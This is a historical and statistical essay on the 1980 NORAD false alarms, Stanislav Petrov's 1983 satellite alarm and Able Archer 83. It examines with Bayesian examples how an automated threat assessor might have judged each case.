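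Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, worried more about what would happen further up the chain of command. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that safeguards "fell short in peacetime and degenerated in a crisis". He quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that planners had built a process that strongly biased the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. If so, the president's decision would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. We cannot tell from June 1980 whether Butler was right, because nobody convened the conference that would have brought in President Carter.

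### Checklists against judgement

Podvig concludes from the same events that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see that the sensors were silent, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers because their procedures told them what to do when numbers appeared. The checklist had no option for saying that they didn't trust the machine and had no idea why it was behaving this way, and they apparently did not feel free to add one. The procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which Podvig thinks also shaped the officers' supposedly independent judgement.

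The White House fact sheet somewhat supports him, since it praised the staff at every post for performing well and "in accordance with established directives", meaning that they followed the checklist.

Judgement did make a difference, so he goes too far if he means otherwise. SAC's commander had the engines shut down within a few minutes on 3 June, and on 6 June the posts did not escalate to a threat assessment conference. Starting engines on a doubtful warning is also defensible as a policy, since a false alarm uses some fuel while a missed attack could destroy the bomber force. That defence is much weaker for 6 June, when SAC had known for three days that the system was showing false attacks.

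Podvig then imagines that the display had shown the assessment of a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of digits. An officer who doubted it could call NORAD, but the call might not help if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion. In 1980 NORAD could at least check its sensors and report that they had detected nothing.

Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether anyone could write a checklist for every possible scenario and whether controllers had enough training to balance the checklist against their own sound judgement. An automated assessor with fixed rules would have the same problem with unforeseen scenarios, because it too would be following a checklist. It is unclear how much discretion the officers gained afterwards. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo of 14 June, records that the Joint Chiefs' operations director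 went over the new interim procedures with all the commands, but what he told them is still withheld from the version released in January 2025.

### If a real attack had followed

The senators were also troubled by the "air of confusion" at the command posts after everybody knew that the data was false. They wondered whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy might plant such data, which Podvig notes would now be called a cyberattack. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

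This partly excuses SAC's actions on 6 June. Podvig finds it hard to justify keeping the bombers on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended, but for most of that time false missiles were still appearing on the display, so SAC could not have used it to recognise real ones.

An automated assessor could make the same mistake faster than people. If it had learned from the incidents of 28 May and 3 June that sudden large numbers full of twos meant a broken chip, it would have correctly overridden the 6 June warning within a second. But if it equated "the display is faulty" with "there is no attack", it would also have overridden a warning of a real attack by 2,020 missiles, or of any attack that began while the chip was malfunctioning. To be safe, it would have to report the two conclusions separately, and judge whether there was an attack only from sensor data that had not passed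 through the faulty machine.

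## Would an automated assessor have dismissed the satellite alarm of September 1983?

Computers produced the false missiles at NORAD, and the lack of sensor detections revealed the error. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor instead. A satellite in the Oko system detected bright infrared light over an American missile base, and a computer south-west of Moscow classified it as missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the alarm.

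### The night at Serpukhov-15

Most of what historians know about the alarm comes from Petrov. According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, the alarm became public only in the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs. Petrov then described the night in several interviews, and the accounts based on them are not entirely consistent.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) follows a book by the journalist David Hoffman, who had interviewed Petrov. In this version the computer rated the launch "high reliability", then reported more launches, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), Petrov told Hoffman that he and his crew were in shock for the first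 15 seconds.

The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also had a picture from the satellites' telescopes. Podvig writes that this picture did not confirm a launch, while Chatham House writes that poor weather made a visual check impossible. Only a clear view showing no missile would have been evidence against an attack.

Chatham House also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched those from the first. Podvig does not mention this match, and it is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the alarm, which depends on where one particular satellite was.

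Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in such a tense year. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the system showed only five, all seemingly from one base. The system was new, and he knew that it gave false alarms. Even the reliability rating bothered him, because it was a 3, the highest level, which Chatham House says the system should not technically have been able to give in those conditions.

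Some accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing. Physics Today mentions this, but also that the radars would not have picked up the missiles until minutes later. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that radar gave the Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack, so their readings could not help him judge whether the alarm was false.

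Petrov reported to the command post of the early-warning army that the alarm was false. Later in life he put the odds of an attack at 50/50, and he told Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. If those were his odds at the time, his report expressed much more confidence than he had. A program that reported a 50% chance of attack would have sent a far more alarming message up the chain than his.

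### Sunlight over Montana

The Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side. Once a day, each satellite climbed to about 32,000 km above northern Europe, where the United States appeared at the edge of the Earth. This angle was meant to prevent false alarms. A missile that had risen out of the lower atmosphere would stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a long stretch of air that absorbed much of it.

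Forden and colleagues believe that a filter also helped, by admitting only a narrow band of infrared light at a wavelength of about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. The water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust radiate strongly in these bands, and the same gases in cold air absorb sunlight there. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in exchange for fewer false alarms. The satellite could not detect a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 km with the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 km with the longer one.

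The satellite on watch that night was Cosmos 1382. It was afternoon in Montana, and a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base would have led to the sun. Forden and colleagues guess that there were scattered high clouds over the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little reaches any one observer. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent the satellite many times more light than usual. Because the clouds were high, the light also passed through less of the air that would normally absorb it. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer reported one launch, then two, then others.

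The Soviet investigation reportedly blamed the software for processing the signal wrongly in difficult lighting, which fits this explanation. The presence of clouds is a guess, since Forden and colleagues offer no weather record from Malmstrom. They point out that in the following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, which would have been a sensible remedy for reflections.

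### The assessor that was already there

The computer at Serpukhov-15 was an automated assessor. It attributed the light to missiles, counted them, graded the threat and rated the reliability of its result. The system's designers were particularly proud that computers rather than people made this assessment. In a 2015 interview quoted by Chatham House, Petrov said, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms".

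This assessor amplified the error by reporting a few bright spots of uncertain origin as a missile attack with the highest reliability rating. It is unclear how it calculated the rating. If the rating depended mainly on the signal's brightness, it would have been highest when clouds were reflecting the sun like mirrors, but that is speculation.

The system's record did not justify much confidence. In his history of the system, Podvig describes satellite malfunctions and software problems throughout the programme. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had blown up this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983.

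Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, uses the Petrov incident to warn about neural networks, which learn patterns from data and make decisions that are hard to explain. She contrasts them with systems that follow fixed rules and therefore decide consistently. But the 1983 alarm came from a conventional algorithm. Consistency would not have helped, because the algorithm would presumably have reported the same five missiles every time it received the same reflections.

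### How much depended on Petrov?

Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world. Chatham House claims that the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", when both sides kept their weapons on near hair-trigger alert and Moscow feared an American first strike.

Podvig thinks this is exaggerated, because Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki.

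Petrov could not have stopped the alarm. It had apparently gone up automatically as far as the General Staff, and his judgement followed in a second message. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but they probably had it already. Officers on at least three higher levels could still assess the alarm, and Podvig thinks someone would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help.

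If nobody had dismissed the alarm, the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command based on the warning, which would have made a launch possible without ordering one. Even after nuclear explosions, they could have decided not to respond. Podvig adds that they might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident.

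Earlier Soviet errors support him to some extent. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode while showing the site to a senior party official, and did not tell his superiors. The General Staff and every command centre below it received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the warning only about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer treated as real an American missile trajectory that the operators used for calibration. Neither error set off the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised the mistake and did not carry out the order.

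The case for greater danger rests partly on who was on duty. Petrov, an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, was covering for a sick colleague. According to Chatham House, Bruce Blair, who met him on occasion, believed Petrov "had not been trained and conditioned" to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. An officer with more conventional training might have confirmed the alarm.

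Podvig makes a strong case that the Soviet Union would not have fired its missiles on the basis of this alarm. Even Chatham House accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not have a policy of launch on warning, which makes it hard to see how retaliation could have followed "very easily". Podvig is less convincing about what the General Staff would have done with a confirmed alarm. He finds no evidence that it considered acting, but hardly any Soviet documents are available, and Forden and colleagues thought it unclear what arrangements for authorising a launch were in force that night. Podvig was one of those colleagues, and their article called the incident "all but disastrous".

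The preliminary command would also have carried a risk, because it would have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A second error would then have been more dangerous than the first. Nobody knows how likely any of this was, or what officers at higher levels thought before Petrov's report arrived.

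### What one alarm was worth

An invented example shows what an assessor should have concluded. Suppose that the chance of an American missile attack on any one night was 1 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 270 over a year. Suppose also that the satellites would detect 95% of attacks, and that the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000.

Over 100 million such nights, there would be 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 false alarms. The satellites would detect 950 of the attacks, so about 0.9% of alarms would be real.

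The alarm showed only five missiles. Suppose that 2% of attacks would begin with about five missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show about that number. The likelihood ratio is then 0.02 divided by 0.5, or 0.04, which lowers the chance that the alarm is real to about 0.04%.

The result changes completely if the assessor's makers have told it that false alarms happen only once in 10 million nights:

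| Over 100 million imaginary nights | False alarm on 1 night in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 night in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.9% | 99% |
| Real alarms showing about five missiles | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms showing about five missiles | about 50,000 | about 5 |
| Chance that a five-missile alarm is real | 0.04% | 79% |

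Both columns use the same satellite, alarm and argument about the number of missiles. With the lower false-alarm rate, an assessor that reasons correctly and gives due weight to there being only five missiles still reports a probable nuclear attack.

The political tension matters much less. If the war scare of 1983 had made an attack a hundred times more likely, raising the chance to 1 in 1,000 per night, the first assessor would still have put the chance of a real attack below 4%. To reach Petrov's 50/50, it would have had to put the chance of an attack that night at about 1 in 40 before the siren sounded. Petrov may have thought an attack was that likely, or he may have trusted the system more than he later suggested. He may also have said "50/50" just to mean he didn't know.

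No operating record could have supported the lower rate. The Soviet Union formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, so by September it had been on full duty for at most about 300 nights. A system that gave a false alarm one night in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 nights. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10 million, its operators would have needed about 30 million nights, or some 80,000 years, without a false alarm. Oko's actual record was not clean either, since Podvig reports that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity.

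A figure like 1 in 10 million could only have come from calculation. An engineer might estimate how often each component fails and how often random noise looks like a missile, and then multiply. Even if the arithmetic were correct, the calculation could omit mirror-like reflections from clouds. Soviet designers did set goals of this kind. Podvig mentions a requirement that an unauthorised launch should be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That requirement concerned a different kind of failure, and it was a goal rather than a measured rate.

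The figure would also have been difficult to correct from experience. If an organisation records a false alarm as an officer's mistake, it will go on underestimating how often its computer is wrong. Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because otherwise they would have had to admit that the authorities had rushed a flawed system into service. He told the Moscow News in 2004 that decorating him would have meant that someone else "had to take the rap", above all the system's developers.

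### One cause counted five times

An assessor with an honest false-alarm rate could still have failed by treating the five launches as five separate pieces of evidence.

In the example, an alarm is 950 times as likely during an attack as otherwise (95% against 0.1%). The first launch report raises the chance of an attack to 0.9%. If the program multiplies the odds by 950 again for the second report, the chance rises to 90%. It is above 99.9% after the third report, and after the fifth the odds are nearly 8 billion to 1 in favour of an attack. The argument that five missiles are too few then hardly matters, because a likelihood ratio of 0.04 still leaves odds of about 300 million to 1.

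This calculation would be right if the false reports had independent causes, but on 26 September they probably shared one. Once the sun was in line with the clouds over Malmstrom, a second false report was much more likely than one in a thousand. Suppose that scattered clouds that had caused one false report would cause several more half the time, and that a real attack would certainly produce several more reports. The four later reports together would then only double the odds of an attack, bringing its probability to about 2%. Allowing for how few missiles were reported would lower that figure further.

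It is not known whether Oko's software made this mistake. The warning did change from a single launch to a missile attack as the reports accumulated, but that would be a reasonable response to five real launches.

Similar double counting could have happened further up the chain. If the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with a second program that read the first one's output, the General Staff would have received the automatic alarm and then a confirmation, both based on the same light from the clouds. Any matching reports from other Oko satellites would also have needed caution, because those satellites relied on the same software. Even stations far apart can give false warnings at the same time. On 25 December 1982, radio noise from the sun set off warnings at two Soviet radar sites, one in Crimea and one in Kazakhstan.

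The satellite over the Atlantic was valuable because its errors would have had different causes from those of Cosmos 1382. From its position, the sun would not line up with the same clouds at the same moment, and Forden and colleagues note that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. If that satellite also gave a false alarm one night in 1,000, independently of the first, an alarm from both would justify multiplying by 950 a second time. The assessor would then be right to put the chance of an attack at 90%, which two reports from Cosmos 1382 alone would not have justified.

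### What other programs would have done

A classifier might well have repeated the mistake. Forden suggests that the rare alignment may have occurred for the first time since Oko became operational the previous year. It was certainly the system's first September on full duty. So many satellites had failed before then that the earlier records must have had large gaps. A classifier trained on those records would have had few or no examples of mirror-like clouds near the equinox. It would have had to assign the bright spots to one of its existing categories, and a compact source of infrared light over a missile base looks a lot like a missile.

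The assessor's confidence score might not have given any warning. Such a score reflects how well the input matches one category of past examples compared with the others, so a classifier can assign high confidence to an input unlike any of its training examples. Designers could add a test for unfamiliar inputs, which might have flagged the reflections. But Oko had never recorded a mass attack either, so a real one would also have looked unfamiliar. An "unfamiliar" result would therefore justify looking for other evidence, but not dismissing the alarm.

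Fixed rules would have dismissed the alarm if an engineer had anticipated the alignment of sun, satellite and missile field that caused it. Such alignments are simple to calculate, and a program could lower its reliability rating for those minutes. The Soviet Union later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. But an enemy could do the same calculation, and if the assessor ignored launches during these alignments, the enemy would know when to attack.

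A language model could have used Petrov's arguments, which are easy to express in words, but it would have needed the information behind them, such as the satellites' failures, the earlier false alarms and the system's rushed entry into service. If it had received only the message "missile attack, five launches, highest reliability" and intelligence reports about American hostility, the small number of missiles would have been almost its only reason to doubt the alarm.

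An automated assessor would therefore probably have overridden the alarm, even without knowing about the clouds, if it had assumed a realistic false-alarm rate and treated the five reports as one event. Oko's own software amplified the alarm. Any program that accepted the reliability rating uncritically or counted each reported launch as new evidence would have done the same, however much computing power it had.

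### If the enemy starts small

Forden quotes Petrov as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Chatham House notes that designers could program the number of missiles into a warning system. But a rule that dismisses small attacks is safe only if no enemy ever starts a war with one.

In January 1995 Russian radars detected a single rocket rising from an island off Norway. It was a scientific rocket sent to study the northern lights, but Forden and colleagues show that its speed, height and the way it shed its stages closely resembled those of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. It was flying away from Russia, so it was not going to hit anything there, but it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off several nuclear explosions at high altitude, blinding the Russian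 radars just before the main attack.

The Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues think the leaders were reassured because Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and detected no launches. President Yeltsin claimed that he had used his nuclear command terminal, but Podvig doubts it and thinks the radar operators had never received Norway's advance notice of the launch. A program with a rule that treated small attacks as false alarms would have dismissed this rocket for the wrong reason, and would also have dismissed a real missile on the same course.

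The Bayesian example can show how much the argument matters. If 20% of attacks began with about five missiles, instead of 2%, the assessor with the realistic false-alarm rate would put the chance of attack at 0.4% instead of 0.04%. It would still rate the alarm as very probably false, as it would have without counting the missiles at all. The assessor with the unrealistic rate would go from 79% to 97%, because its only real protection against accepting the alarm was the assumption that attacks rarely start with so few missiles.

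The argument also depended on luck, since the number of false missiles depended on the clouds. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired if the reflections had produced hundreds of launches. Podvig's account of the procedures makes that unlikely, but the assessor would have had a harder problem, because Petrov's best argument would then have supported a real attack. If 90% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms showed hundreds of missiles, the chance of a real attack would have been about 46%, even with the realistic false-alarm rate.

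It would be safer for an assessor to treat a small number of missiles as a reason to wait. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate, so Moscow would have lost little by waiting ten minutes or so for the radars. Meanwhile the assessor could watch for further launches, though not with Oko alone. Oko covered the missile fields in the United States but not the oceans, so only the radars could have detected missiles fired from submarines.

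A government can wait only if it does not intend to fire first. Soviet procedures in 1983 allowed time to wait. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine mentions reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as a condition for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig is not sure that the actual procedures have changed. If they have, and a program wrongly reported five missiles with the highest reliability, an officer in Petrov's position and his superiors would have much less time to discover the error.

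## What did each side misread during Able Archer 83?

Six weeks after the satellite alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, and parts of the Soviet air force went on alert. Soviet listeners picked up a real exercise and American listeners picked up a real alert, so any mistake was in how each side judged the other's intentions, not in the sensors. American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not feared an attack. Historians still disagree about whether the analysts were right.

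### The exercise

Able Archer was an annual exercise for headquarters, not troops, in which staff officers practised the step from conventional to nuclear war. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) includes a summary by the historian of NATO's European command. In the script, an enemy called Orange, which plainly represented the Warsaw Pact, attacked on 4 November and used chemical weapons from 6 November. The officers began playing out the scenario on 7 November, when NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on using nuclear weapons. His first simulated strikes, on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries, did not stop the advance. He requested more strikes late on 9 November, and the last were simulated on the morning of 11 November.

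NATO's summary and an American after-action report both date the exercise to 7–11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal Survival, corrects a historian who wrote that it started on 2 November. But a British intelligence report from March 1984, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025), also gave 2 November. The difference matters because the Soviet alert began that evening, which looks odd if the exercise was still five days away.

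The British report suggests an explanation for the Soviet alert. In earlier years, the exercise began with NATO's forces already at general alert. In 1983, messages sent beforehand moved them there on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. NATO had also substantially changed its procedures and message formats for using nuclear weapons. Soviet listeners may therefore have followed NATO through every stage towards war, in formats they didn't know, before the exercise officially began. No document shows that this set off the Soviet alert.

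Among the exercise's other new features, Jones lists a move to alternate war headquarters, new procedures for consulting Washington and London, and officers who kept mistakenly calling B-52 flights "strikes". Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Able Archer came at the end of a much larger series of exercises, Autumn Forge, for which the United States had flown about 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence.

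In some respects, though, the exercise was milder than before. According to NATO's summary, it had less nuclear play than in previous years. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the East German defence minister expected 250,000 troops to take part that autumn, compared with 410,000 in earlier years. Washington also kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

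### What the Soviet forces did

The most detailed account comes from Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. He described the episode in a January 1989 memo, shortly before he retired. The State Department printed the memo in 2021 in an *Editorial Note* to its official history of the period.

On the evening of 4 November, the US National Security Agency reported that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert two days earlier. They had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron, at Neuruppin, apparently got permission to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had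 never actually loaded before.

A second report, on 2 December, covered the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. The head of the Soviet air forces had ordered an alert for all its units. The alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Perroots sent his memo to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the White House on intelligence. The board investigated, and its secret report of February 1990 described further Soviet measures. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the report.

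| Soviet response | Source | How well attested |
|---|---|---|
| More than 36 intelligence flights over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas | The board, in Jones and colleagues | Well; the motive is the board's guess |
| No flights except intelligence flights, 4–10 November | The board; Perroots's memo | Well, though a weekend and a Soviet holiday fell in the same week |
| Armed aircraft on alert in East Germany | Signals intelligence; overhead photographs of one base | Well for the alert; the number of aircraft is an extrapolation |
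| Nuclear preparations in the 4th Air Army | One signals intelligence report, quoted by Perroots | Explicit, but the report itself is still secret |
| Helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to combat units | The board, in Jones and colleagues | Poorly for outsiders, who cannot see the evidence behind it |
| Higher alert and launch drills at some long-range missile bases | A Soviet officer's interview of 2007, in Miles | One man's memory; he linked it to the holiday |

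The alert was limited. CIA reviewers who commented on Perroots's memo wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture. Marshal Akhromeev, then deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, later denied there had been a general alert.

Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, correctly objects that the memo does not prove that any aircraft at Neuruppin carried a live nuclear weapon, since an unfamiliar load need not be nuclear. But his article does not address the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations. He also claims that Perroots changed his mind only because of what KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky later revealed. But according to the memo, the December report had already made the picture "much more ominous", and Perroots spent the next six months trying to interest his colleagues in it. Gordievsky's information reached him in 1985.

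### The estimate of 1984

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment written by Fritz Ermarth, their senior analyst for the Soviet Union. It stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". A second estimate repeated this judgment in August.

The analysts thought the Soviet talk of war was propaganda, meant to frighten Western Europeans into opposing the new American missiles that NATO was about to station there. They found an ordinary military or political reason for each Soviet measure. They also argued that Moscow, by alerting only selected air units, had "clearly revealed" that it saw no possibility of a NATO attack. Ermarth later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

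Soviet leaders did use the fear of war as propaganda. Miles quotes a Kremlin foreign policy adviser who admitted, "we scared our own people". But the leaders may also have felt the fear they exaggerated.

The argument that the limited alert shows Soviet leaders were not afraid is weaker than it looks, because it rests only on what frightened leaders would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frightened leaders would alert all their forces in 60% of cases and only selected air units in 30%, while calm leaders would respond to a routine exercise by alerting selected air units in 10% of cases. Frightened leaders would then be less likely to order a limited alert than a full one, but still three times as likely to order a limited alert as calm leaders. Observing a limited alert would raise an initial 10% estimate of the chance of real fear to 25%. If calm leaders ordered limited alerts in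 half of all cases, the same observation would instead lower the estimate from 10% to about 6%. The analysts therefore needed to know how often Soviet forces reacted this way to an exercise, and they called the reaction "somewhat greater than usual".

The analysts also acknowledged in the estimate that they were uncertain about what Soviet leaders thought of the United States and how the Politburo made decisions, and that they had been unable to examine in detail how Moscow might have assessed NATO's recent exercises. They were nonetheless "confident" of their conclusion.

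Some officials in Washington were still worried. In June the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memo on the unusual Soviet measures, and Reagan called them "really scary". The State Department asked for a version of the estimate that it could share with other NATO members, and this version left out Able Archer and the Soviet reaction. That may be one reason senior participants in the exercise told NATO's historian in 2006 that they remembered no war scare.

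### What the board concluded

The board studied hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a ...".

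The board was more careful about what Soviet commanders had believed than that phrase suggests. It wrote that they "may have been seriously concerned" that Able Archer was cover for an attack, and acknowledged that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

The board's criticism of the 1984 estimates is more convincing than its own account of Soviet fears. According to the *Editorial Note*, the board complained that the analysts had defended a single interpretation by explaining away the facts that did not fit. They had never specified what precautions they would expect if Moscow feared an attack, so it is unclear what could have changed their minds. They also had not warned readers about the consequences of being wrong. The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink* quotes the board's finding that the judgements about Soviet leaders' intentions were overconfident,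 "since little intelligence, human or technical, existed to support them". The board wanted future estimates on such matters to set out several scenarios and compare the risks of each.

The board admitted that it had the advantage of hindsight. Its most important later source was Gordievsky, who had spied for Britain while working in the KGB's London office and escaped from Moscow in 1985. He described RYAN and said that KGB headquarters had come to expect a Western attack, probably under cover of an exercise. He also remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. From this he concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a first strike had begun.

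Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing of the Soviet air force's alert. Gordievsky's account and the intercepts are therefore more valuable together, since neither could have inspired the other, but they show different things. Gordievsky reported a fear among intelligence officers, while the intercepts showed what air commanders had ordered but not why. Gordievsky had never believed in the threat and suspected that the whole campaign might be a political manoeuvre in Moscow. Nobody has found the telegram, and none of the KGB documents he smuggled out connects RYAN with Able Archer.

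### The case against a war scare

Mark Kramer called the episode a "non-crisis" in the title of a chapter published in German in 2013, and Miles draws on his work. Both object that accounts of the scare rely on Western guesses about what people in Moscow were thinking. They looked instead at documents and interviews from the Soviet side.

East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that the nuclear part was for training and did not reflect a real intention to attack. A Czechoslovak report on Autumn Forge covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. One officer of the Soviet General Staff said that his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear release circuits every hour and believed they would recognise a real order. Several other Soviet generals denied in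 interviews that anyone had expected an attack, and one said he didn't understand his interviewer's special interest in the exercise.

Kramer also noted that the Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mostly domestic matters. In September, by contrast, it had held an emergency meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, so urgent talks might have taken place at his bedside, but his bodyguards remembered no such visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise had never come up.

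This is strong evidence that the top leadership did not think it was days away from a nuclear war, but much weaker evidence about what the air force thought. The East German defence minister briefed his leader in mid-September, and the Czechoslovak report dates from 1984, so neither shows what Soviet air commanders feared in the first week of November. The interviews took place years later, and a general might not want to admit that an exercise had frightened him. Most of the relevant Soviet files remain closed.

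The questions may also have been too narrow. In an interview that Jones published, Akhromeev did not remember Able Archer, but he called Autumn Forge and Reforger, the troop airlift, NATO's most dangerous exercises. A Soviet officer who had worried about the whole series could truthfully have told an interviewer that Able Archer meant nothing to him. However, Akhromeev also insisted that nobody had considered war imminent.

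A February 1984 analysis from the Soviet General Staff gives some support to the idea that the Soviets were afraid. In it, a Colonel Levadov wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so realistic that it was difficult to tell training from preparations for large-scale aggression. The analysis appeared in a confidential journal for Soviet officers, so it was not aimed at Western peace movements. But such journals routinely urged officers to be vigilant, and the passage does not show that anyone had mistaken an exercise for preparations to attack.

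Miles points out that the alert ended on 9 November, which he says was the day the scenario turned nuclear, so Soviet forces relaxed just when a hidden attack would have been most likely. The dates don't fit this exactly, since NATO's commander had asked for guidance on nuclear weapons on 7 November, and according to the board the flying ban lasted until 10 November. Still, Soviet forces were apparently back to normal before the last simulated strikes on 11 November. Leaders who still believed that the exercise might conceal an attack would hardly have allowed that. Perhaps Rupp's report or the silence on the release circuits had reassured them, or perhaps they had never been worried.

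The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Jones wrote elsewhere in 2013 that the Kremlin "genuinely did fear" that full-scale war might be imminent. But the National Security Archive (2018), where he had worked for years, found no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch and claimed only that the confrontation had raised the risk of war through miscalculation. Miles accepts that the period was tense and that some Soviet units went on alert. The remaining dispute is over whether the people who ordered the alert thought an attack might really be coming.

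The CIA reviewers also suggested that Andropov might have used the KGB to exaggerate the threat because he needed the army's support in his rise to power. This possibility fits neither camp well, because some officers could then have sincerely feared a danger that their own leader had inflated.

### Perroots decides to wait

Perroots saw the report on the East German bases on the morning of 5 November. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was unusual and probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the real readiness of their own aircraft. Perroots advised him to watch the situation carefully instead, because there was not enough evidence to justify raising readiness.

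He did not know about the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations, the ban on flying or the KGB's search for signs of an attack. Because of its source, the information on the 4th Air Army was not available in near real time, and his command's intelligence centre did not receive such highly classified reports electronically anyway. The weekend and the 7 November holiday could explain the lack of flying. A formal warning condition was not raised until around 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany.

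The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* misleadingly compares Perroots with Petrov, as an officer who "chose to ignore warnings". Petrov judged that the reported missiles did not exist, whereas Perroots never doubted that the Soviet aircraft were on alert. He doubted only that they were about to attack, and he had a reasonable explanation for what they were doing.

The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and wrote that the officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". This is a little harsh. He had a plausible harmless explanation, which may well have been correct, and waiting for better evidence was a judgement, not just instinct. But he was also lucky not to have the reports that emerged later, which were accurate but might have led him to recommend the more dangerous course. He admitted in his 1989 memo that he was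 not sure what he would have advised if he had had them at the time.

Arming American aircraft in earnest would have been dangerous because of what NATO was rehearsing. That weekend its forces were simulating an alert level called State Orange, and air bases were practicing the preparation of combat aircraft. Gordievsky later said that analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to start from exactly that level. Soviet observers would have seen the rehearsal turn real just when they had been told to watch for it.

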